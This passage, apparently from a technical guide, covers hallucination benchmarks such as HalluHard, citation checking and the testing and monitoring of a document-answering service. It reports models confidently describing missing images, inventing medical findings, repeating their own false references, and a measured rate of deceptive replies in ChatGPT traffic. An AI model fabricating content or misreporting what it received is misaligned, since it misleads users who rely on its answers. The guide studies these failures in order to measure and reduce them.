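- 250 on law, mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, such as whether a court would admit a witness's account of a defendant's travel plans
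- 250 on research, written from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30
- 250 on medicine, written from published clinical guidelines
- 200 on programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir

After each of the first two answers, another model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. In law, research and medicine, the prompt tells the model to cite a source wherever it relies on one. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is false or the source does not support it. For programming, the judge reads each answer as a whole and fails it if it contains an invented package, import or function, such as "pandas.read_jsonl", which looks like part of a popular Python library but does not exist.

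To limit the cost, the researchers scored 500 of the 950 conversations: 100 in each of the three subjects with cited answers and all 200 in programming. They sampled up to five claims from each cited answer, so at most 1,500 per subject. The table gives the percentage of claims (or of whole answers, for programming) that failed.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
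|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Both versions of GPT-5.2 in the table used reasoning. Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The improvement came mostly from research and medicine, where the models did very badly without search. Search did not improve GPT-5.2's results on law or Claude's on programming, and the small increases in those two cells could easily be chance.

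The judge counts a reference with the wrong year as false even if a reader could still find the source, and it counts a claim as unsupported if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with the wrong citation also fails. The rates therefore measure how often a reader could not rely on the citations, and the share of claims that are untrue is probably smaller. However, the judge does not count a claim as a hallucination if it cannot open the page needed to check it, which can lower the rates.

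In May 2026, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* still described Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search as the strongest systems and put both their hallucination rates at about 30 per cent. That matches the paper's average for Claude, but the paper's average for GPT-5.2 is 38 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, so these figures describe the products of late 2025.

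More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 per cent with reasoning switched off, 28.8 at low effort, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent at every tested effort level. Greater effort produced answers with more references and claims, and so more opportunities for error.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

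For the research questions, *HalluHard* also gives separate rates for false references and unsupported content. With search, Claude's false references fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent of claims, and its unsupported content fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. These categories overlap because a claim that cites a non-existent paper normally falls into both. Subtracting the false references from the total failures leaves the claims that cite a real source incorrectly.

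| Model | False reference | Real source, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement with search corresponds to the fall in false references. Nearly half of its claims cited a real source that did not support them, with or without search. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, because GPT-5.2 cited many more real sources with it. Among claims that cited a real source, search reduced the unsupported share from 66 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 74 to 24 per cent for Claude.

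Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they retrieved. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have seen little more than a title and an abstract. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to open and summarise correctly. Its lower rate is therefore partly a result of using easier sources, and someone who needs the findings of a particular paper may not get the same benefit.

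These errors are harder for a reader to catch than invented references. The researchers give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", citing the paper that introduced the test. According to that paper, answers must not change over time. A reader who only clicked the link would find a real paper about SimpleQA and be satisfied.

### Legal research tools

Specialist products that search a curated database have the same weakness. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, tested tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering legal questions. The title refers to LexisNexis's advertised claim of "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4. The study counted an answer as a hallucination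 if it was wrong or if it cited a source, even a real one, that did not support it.

Those tests date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the current versions of the products. *HalluHard*, which took 200 of its legal questions from the same study, is the closest thing to a newer test, but it covers general models rather than legal products. With search, about a third of the claims by both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed.

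The Stanford figures are shares of answers and the newer ones are shares of claims, so this does not mean that general models have only just reached the level of the 2024 tools. If a third of claims fail and each answer contains several, probably well over a third of answers contain at least one failed claim.

### False references in later turns

In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose as the conversation went on. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, much as ChatGPT followed a wrong opening "Yes" with arguments for it in the snowballing tests. Each new prompt contains the whole conversation so far, including any false reference, without distinguishing that reference from text the user supplied.

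To test this, they counted how many of the false references in the first answers to research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20 per cent) without reasoning and 19 of 152 (12.5 per cent) with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4 per cent).

Direct repetition as infrequent as Claude's can't explain much of a rising failure rate. The follow-up questions may also have become harder. In law, for example, the researchers told the model writing them to be "specific and focused" on precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions call for details that a model is less likely to have learned. In programming, failures became less common in later turns, which the researchers attribute to the questions narrowing from building something to fixing one function.

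Repetition can be prevented, however much of the increase it accounts for. A program can check references after every turn and remove false ones before the model reads them again.

### Facts a model has barely seen

The researchers also wanted to know when models abstain, so they wrote 350 short questions for models to answer without documents. Some were about obscure but real items, such as the dimensions of "Surface 6", an artwork by Abir Karmakar, or the identifier of a medical paper with six citations. Others used the same templates for invented works and papers, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by a non-existent artist.

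Models tended to abstain on the invented items and fabricate details about the real ones. The researchers suggest that invented titles don't appear in the training text, while obscure real ones appear just enough to prompt a guess. This fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy, whose familiar name suppressed the default refusal. It also means that a test built only from invented names, like some HalluLens tasks, may make a model look more cautious than it is.

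The same pattern appears in programming. GPT-5 without reasoning failed on 29 per cent of answers about Python, the most widely documented of the four languages, compared with 62 per cent for Elixir and 63 per cent for Scala.

A model that decides when to search may skip the search for a fact it has only partly learned. Developers can prevent this by requiring a search for every question that asks for a name, date, number or reference. Reasoning may also help, but not in every model. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

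### Checking an answer claim by claim

A model can misreport a document it has just read, so some systems check the finished answer against the sources. Suppose the assistant tells the employee, "You must give 12 weeks' notice in writing, but your manager may accept less in an emergency." A checker splits this into claims, as some benchmarks do, then finds the most relevant passage for each claim and tests whether the passage supports the claim.

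| Claim | Handbook | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 12 weeks | States 12 weeks | Supported |
| Notice must be in writing | Does not mention writing | Unsupported |
| A manager may accept less in an emergency | States this | Supported |

However, splitting can drop a qualifier. If the checker extracted "The manager may accept less" without "in an emergency", it would be checking a broader claim than the assistant made.

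The support test checks whether someone who read only the passage would have to accept the claim. Unlike a similarity score, it should distinguish a sentence that says "12 weeks" from a nearly identical one that says "8 weeks". A language model usually runs the test, either a general one with suitable instructions or a small one trained for the purpose.

The checker in *HalluHard* also has to find the sources. For each claim, a model writes a web search, looks at five results and decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it refines the search, for up to five rounds. In each round, the program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It cuts their text into blocks and passes the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words, to GPT-5-mini, which judges the reference and the content separately. If GPT-5-mini cannot decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web more freely.

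### How often the checkers are right

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The researchers then compared three automated checkers with the labels the students agreed on. One checker was SAFE, an older method that reads only the short snippets shown in search results, and another was an OpenAI model with web search.

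| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| *HalluHard*'s checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |

By this measure, the problem of checking whether a reference exists is nearly solved, but verifying its content remains harder. HalluHard's checker had the highest agreement on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. Its 3-point lead is only about four claims, so the ranking is uncertain.

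Agreement rates can also make a checker look better than it is when most claims are unsupported. If the ten answers were as poor as Claude Opus 4.5's answers to research questions without search, a program that rejected every claim would agree with the students about 84 per cent of the time, more often than SAFE did. To judge a checker, a developer needs to know how many unsupported claims it catches and how many supported ones it rejects.

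Suppose a checker is right 88 per cent of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. If 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, as in Claude's answers with search, the checker would miss about 4 of those and wrongly reject about 8 of the 70 supported ones. Deleting every rejected claim would reduce the unsupported share from 30 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. However, the reader would lose about 8 supported claims and could not tell which of the remaining 65 or so were unsupported.

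Many mistakes happen because the checker reads too little text. SAFE can reject a true claim when a snippet leaves out the table or footnote that supports it. A vague phrase in a snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim. Opening the full document helps, but a checker that keeps only 1,500 words may still discard the passage that matters. In programming, a checker that sees only one line may report that a function does not exist when the answer defined it a few lines earlier, so the researchers gave their programming judge the complete answer.

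The documents used to test models can also be too easy. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarise documents, using its own detection model to check the summaries. It later introduced a harder set of documents because the leading models' scores had bunched together. A very low rate of unfaithful summaries on the original set is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle longer or more technical material.

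### Exact quotations

When an assistant quotes the words it relied on, a program can check the quotation without a language model by searching the source for exactly the same characters. If a handbook says "employees must give 12 weeks' notice", a quotation with "8 weeks" will fail, however plausible it looks. The check takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time.

Harmless formatting differences can make a real quotation fail the check. PDF files often split words at the end of a line, and a document may use curly quotation marks where the model writes straight ones. The program should standardise spaces, line breaks and punctuation in both texts before comparing them. It should not accept other near matches, because a quotation with one wrong digit is also a near match.

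An exact match proves only that the quoted words are in the document. The assistant could quote the 12-week rule correctly, stop before the exception and tell an employee with a family emergency that nothing can be done. It could also quote the old edition word for word. The support test still has to compare the assistant's conclusion with the text around the quotation, and the program has to confirm that the document is current.

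## Building, testing and monitoring a deployed system

Comparing an answer with a document helps only if the model was given the right document. A deployed service needs safeguards before and after the model writes, people to handle doubtful answers, and tests that estimate how many fabrications still get through.

### One request, from upload to answer

Suppose a company runs a service that answers questions about documents. An employee uploads a 60-page supplier contract and asks what the company would owe if it ended the contract on 28 February 2027. The contract runs to 31 December 2027, and the charge for leaving early is 25 per cent of the remaining monthly fees.

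The program should first confirm that it has a readable file. Uploads can fail, and a scanned PDF may contain images of pages without text. If 60 pages yield only 200 characters, the program should stop and ask for another copy before the model writes anything.

Models often answer questions even when the content they need is missing. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often its models still answered. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 did so 87 per cent of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning 9 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content and rewarded responses that acknowledged it could not complete them.

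Later versions did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the rates for two of them, broken down by how tightly the prompt restricted the form of the answer.

| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

The test may have changed between the two reports, so the 9 per cent for GPT-5 cannot safely be compared with these figures. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is clearer. OpenAI attributes part of it to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which do not allow the model to report a missing image.

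In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about missing images in 20 categories. On average, the models confidently described them more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5's rate on charts was low, perhaps because its training had included similar tasks, and was a poor guide to its rate on other subjects. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in model testing, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100 per cent.

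They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Its findings included heart attacks and skin cancer, and abnormal findings were more common overall than normal ones and refusals. The descriptions read just like those of real images, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a failed upload.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that stopped models from describing blank images but also made them refuse to answer about some valid ones. It found that the remaining errors mostly involved a real image of the right kind but the wrong one. A service should therefore check that a file is the right one as well as readable, for example by looking for the supplier's name. The experiments used images, not contracts, but the check is easy enough to be worth making anyway.

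Next, the program selects the text to include in the prompt. The clause on early termination, the definitions it relies on and any amendments may be enough. Adding the rest of the contract and the employee's earlier chats would make the prompt longer, and Roig found that fabrication tends to increase with length. But if the program leaves out an amendment that cut the charge to 10 per cent, the model will output the old figure of 25 per cent with an accurate quotation from the contract. The program should also count tokens so that it doesn't cut off the end of a long document without warning.

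The developer should have chosen the model and temperature by testing them on questions like this one. In Roig's tests, the model mattered far more than the temperature, so it makes sense to compare models first. The temperature that the model's developer recommends is a reasonable starting point, and the main reason to change it is frequent loops.

The model should find the rule, but ordinary code should do the arithmetic. Ten monthly fees remain, for March to December. The contract gives a fee of £4,000, but the supplier has since raised it to £4,200, and only the accounts database contains the new figure. The program looks up the fee and calculates:

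10 × £4,200 × 0.25 = £10,500

A model working from the contract alone would probably answer £10,000, which is wrong but looks well supported.

The service may also require a fixed output format, with fields for the rule, a quotation, a page number and a status. A program can enforce this format by giving a probability of zero to any token that would break it. The answer can still be false. Enforcing the format can even force a fabrication, because a field that accepts only digits will contain a number even when the contract doesn't. Every field must therefore allow a value such as "not found".

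Finally, the program searches the contract for the quotation, checks whether the passage supports each claim, and may calculate an uncertainty score. If the draft passes, the employee sees the answer with its quotation and page number. If the contract has no clause on leaving early, the service declines to answer and lists the pages it searched. If two clauses conflict, or a mistake would be expensive, it sends the question to a person.

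### An error budget

An error budget shows how many fabrications each safeguard removes. Suppose a service drafts 10,000 answers a week and 500 of them contain a fabrication. An automated checker catches 80 per cent of the fabrications and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the other 9,500 answers.

- Fabrications flagged: 500 × 0.80 = 400
- Good answers flagged: 9,500 × 0.04 = 380
- Answers sent to reviewers: 400 + 380 = 780
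- Fabrications that slip past the checker: 500 − 400 = 100

If the reviewers miss 30 per cent of the flagged fabrications, they let 120 through. The checker missed another 100, so 220 fabrications reach users. The two safeguards reduce the error rate from 5 per cent to a little over 2 per cent. At three minutes per answer, the reviews take 39 hours a week.

The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

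| Change | Answers to review | Fabrications reaching users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 220 |
| Checker catches 90% | 830 | 185 |
| Checker wrongly flags only 2% of good answers | 590 | 220 |
| Reviewers miss 15% | 780 | 160 |
| Model fabricates in 250 answers | 590 | 110 |

Halving the model's errors helps most and also reduces the reviewers' work. Halving the share of fabrications that reviewers miss helps more than halving the share that the checker misses, because reviewers currently let more through. If the checker caught only half of the fabrications, the priority would be different.

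### Why safeguards fail together

A second checker that also misses 20 per cent of fabrications would reduce the 100 missed fabrications to 20 only if its misses were independent of the first checker's. If both checkers use the same model, the second may miss 80 of those 100.

A model that repeats a misconception in an answer will probably accept it when checking that answer. Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different errors, so checking with a model from a different family helps. But if the search program retrieves last year's handbook, every model that reads it will approve the same outdated figure. An exact search for a quotation, a comparison of dates and a lookup in the accounts database fail for different reasons than a language model does, so they add more protection than a second check by the same model.

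Shared parts can also distort the measurement of a safeguard. *Grounded Optimization*, a July 2026 study, used a model to rewrite 25 synthetic résumés for particular jobs. The unprotected system produced an average of 2.48 detected errors per résumé. With five safeguards, the figure fell to 0.12, a reduction of 95 per cent. The safeguards were:

- instructions not to change facts such as employers and qualifications
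- release dates in the prompt, to stop the model from adding a 2022 technology to a job that ended in 2019
- a program that looked for cloud services from providers absent from the original résumé
- a count of jobs and bullet points, to detect lost material
- a second model that could reject the result

The table gives the number of errors across all 25 résumés at T = 0.

| Detected error | No safeguards | All five safeguards |
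|---|---|---|
| Technology newer than the job | 7 | 1 |
| Cloud service from a new provider | 55 | 0 |
| Lost bullet points | 0 | 0 |
| Changed employer or job title | 0 | 2 |

The zero for cloud services was inevitable because the same software removed these errors and then counted those left, so it could not detect any it had missed. Without that row, errors fell from 7 to 3, or by 57 per cent. At T = 1, the same calculation gives a fall from 9 to 6.

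The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also think the two changed titles are probably false alarms, and give the example of "Senior Data Analyst" becoming "Lead Data Analyst". That seems too generous, because an employer might read "Lead" as a promotion the candidate never received.

The test of the instructions alone gives more convincing evidence. With the other four safeguards switched off, the detectors found no errors at T = 0, and this time nothing had removed the cloud services before the errors were counted. However, this result comes from one model at one temperature.

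In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five procedures for improving a model's answers to industrial tasks without retraining it. They ran each procedure 100 times, and a judge compared every result with an ordinary answer.

| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add descriptions and normal ranges to raw sensor readings | 100 | 0 | 0 |
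| Divide the task among four agents | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Supply a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeat until two successive answers agree | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts, then write from them | 34 | 25 | 41 |

GPT-5 wrote and judged the answers, so it may have missed its own errors. It may also have rated longer answers higher, and the added sensor descriptions tended to make answers longer. A person reviewed 20 of those results and agreed that they were improvements, but nobody scored all the answers against an answer key.

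All 100 runs behind the perfect score used the same fault in the same cooling system, so they show that the descriptions reliably helped with that fault but not whether they would help with others. The last procedure shows that an extra step can do harm. The model dropped requirements such as monitoring and security while extracting the facts, and the second step could not recover them. Freeman and colleagues mostly fixed this by supplying the original request again at the second step, which raised the share of better answers to 8 out of 10.

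### What human reviewers miss

The 30 per cent miss rate in the error budget is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence for the real figure. For the *GPT-5 System Card*, people and an automated grader with web access judged whether the same claims were true, and they agreed on only 75 per cent of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. This suggests that people miss errors even when checking facts is their whole task, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they missed.

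The two students who labelled claims for *HalluHard* agreed with each other much more often, but they spent about five minutes on each claim. If each of the 780 flagged answers contained five claims, checking them at that pace would take 325 hours a week. Reviewers who have three minutes per answer, or 39 hours a week in total, will have to skim.

A service can make reviewers' work easier by showing each claim beside the passage that is supposed to support it. It can also measure how often reviewers miss errors by adding known errors to the queue. If they miss 30 of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably between 21 and 40 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, between about 184 and 260 fabrications would then reach users each week.

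Professional review does not always catch invented references. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report after an academic found that it cited works that do not exist. Pascal Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* gives the repayment as A$97,587.11 from a contract worth A$440,000, but the essay names Claude, an AI model, as its author, so it is weak evidence for the exact sum. A reviewer with no expertise in the report's subject could have found the invented references by looking each one up.

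Lawyers have made the same mistake many times. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions involving material invented by AI, usually false citations. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

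The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day after that. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. The count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, and it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Courts are a relatively good place to catch false citations because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case, while most business reports have no reader with a similar reason to check.

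UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

### Testing before release

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "confabulation" for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. It recommends verifying sources and citations before release and during operation, and warns against generalizing from narrow or anecdotal tests.

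A broad test includes questions whose answers are not in the documents. A developer can create them by deleting the relevant clause, uploading a blank page or attaching another supplier's contract. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes similar tests that Anthropic has used. One set of 500 prompts has missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and another 500 require tools the model does not have.

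The developer should count fabrications on unanswerable questions separately from needless refusals on answerable ones, so that a service cannot appear reliable by refusing every question.

Running the answerable questions with the documents removed is also useful, because if a model can answer a question about a contract without the contract, that question does not test whether the service reads documents. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six image and video tests without the images. They then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays themselves. It beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average by using patterns in the questions.

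The test should use the same prompt, temperature and document length as the live service. A test with short documents would not have shown how often GLM 4.6 fabricated with long ones. Each question also needs several runs, since output can vary even at T = 0 and a single run may miss a fault.

However, repeated runs cannot replace new questions. If a developer asks each question m times, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on the same question, the results are worth roughly this many independent ones:

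total results / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each of 100 questions is run ten times and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results give about as much information as 182 independent ones. If a model always gave the same result on a question, the correlation would be 1, and the 1,000 results would give only as much information as 100.

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, but the exact calculation is better when there are very few trials. Two of the revised procedures that Freeman and colleagues tried won all ten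 of their comparisons, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent at the same confidence level.

Comparing two versions takes many more trials. If their fabrication rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of questions needed for each version is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 allows a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one. The developer needs about 2,200 questions per version to distinguish 5 per cent from 7 per cent, and about 8,200 to distinguish 5 per cent from 6 per cent.

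The formula assumes that each version answers different questions. Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed, because only questions where their results differ help show which is better. If they differ on 4 per cent of questions, about 800 questions are enough to detect the same two-point gap. Random variation between runs makes them differ more often, which raises the number needed.

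### Running the service

Test results apply only to the system the developer tested. Many providers offer both a fixed version of a model and a general name that points to the latest one. A service should use the fixed version and keep a record of the prompt, search index, checker and thresholds used with it. An upgrade needs a new test even when the new model is better overall, as GPT-5.2's results with missing images show.

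For each request, the service should log the file it received, the text it extracted, the passages it gave the model, the settings, the answer and the results of every check. Without the extracted text, an investigator can't tell whether the model ignored a clause or never received it. These logs may contain confidential information, so the company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

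Removing personal details from logs can affect measurements of fabrication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts on typical ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details may have caused false alarms. For example, if the process changed a name in the source but not in the answer, a correct answer would look invented.

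Loops are easier to detect. When a long phrase has appeared several times, the program can stop the model and try again from the beginning, perhaps at a slightly higher temperature. After one or two failed retries, the service should decline the request or pass it to a person.

Retrying after a failed fact check is riskier. Suppose the document has no answer, the model invents a different one on each attempt, and the checker catches 80 per cent of inventions independently. If the service makes up to four attempts, the chance that it shows the user a fabrication is:

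1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

If a model invented something on each of four independent attempts, a checker that lets through 20 per cent of inventions would let at least one through 59 per cent of the time. A safer rule is to fall back on something known to be sound. The résumé system, for instance, restored the original text where repeated rewrites had lost material.

Before releasing a new version, a developer can replay old requests through it. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the final reply with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and used an automated system to look for prohibited content. It tested the method by replaying conversations through GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with those from real use. The estimated rates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real ones, with larger errors for rare problems. This supports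 using replay to estimate common failures, although fabrication may be harder to label than prohibited content.

A staged release gives the new version a small share of live requests. If that share is 5 per cent of 10,000 requests a week, the new version will answer 500. Even if staff grade every answer, they will need more than four weeks to collect the 2,200 required to tell a 5 per cent fabrication rate from 7 per cent. Early stages are more useful for finding obvious faults, such as unreadable files, broken formats and loops. The developer should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, and should keep the old model, prompt and search index together so that the service can return to them quickly.

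Some warning signs need no human grading. A sudden change in the share of empty files, refusals, loops or flagged answers may mean that a supplier has changed its document format or that the provider has altered the model. The service should track these shares separately for different kinds of request, because an overall average can hide a decline in one kind. In OpenAI's figures, for example, the share of real ChatGPT traffic in which the model was deceptive fell from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, even though answers about missing images became much less honest.

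User complaints are useful but incomplete because people report only the errors they notice. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but the share of responses with at least one error fell by only 3 per cent because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. A company that tracks only the accuracy of claims could report a large improvement that its users hardly notice.

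Auditing ordinary answers is the only way to find the fabrications that both the checker and users miss. In the error budget, the checker passes 9,220 answers, of which 100, or about 1.1 per cent, contain a fabrication. A random sample of 300 of these answers would include about three with fabrications. That is enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it well, because three in 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. Four weekly samples of 300 would narrow the range to about 0.6 to 1.8 per cent. Auditors should save each fabrication they find, along with its source file, so that the developer can try the same request on the next version before releasing it.
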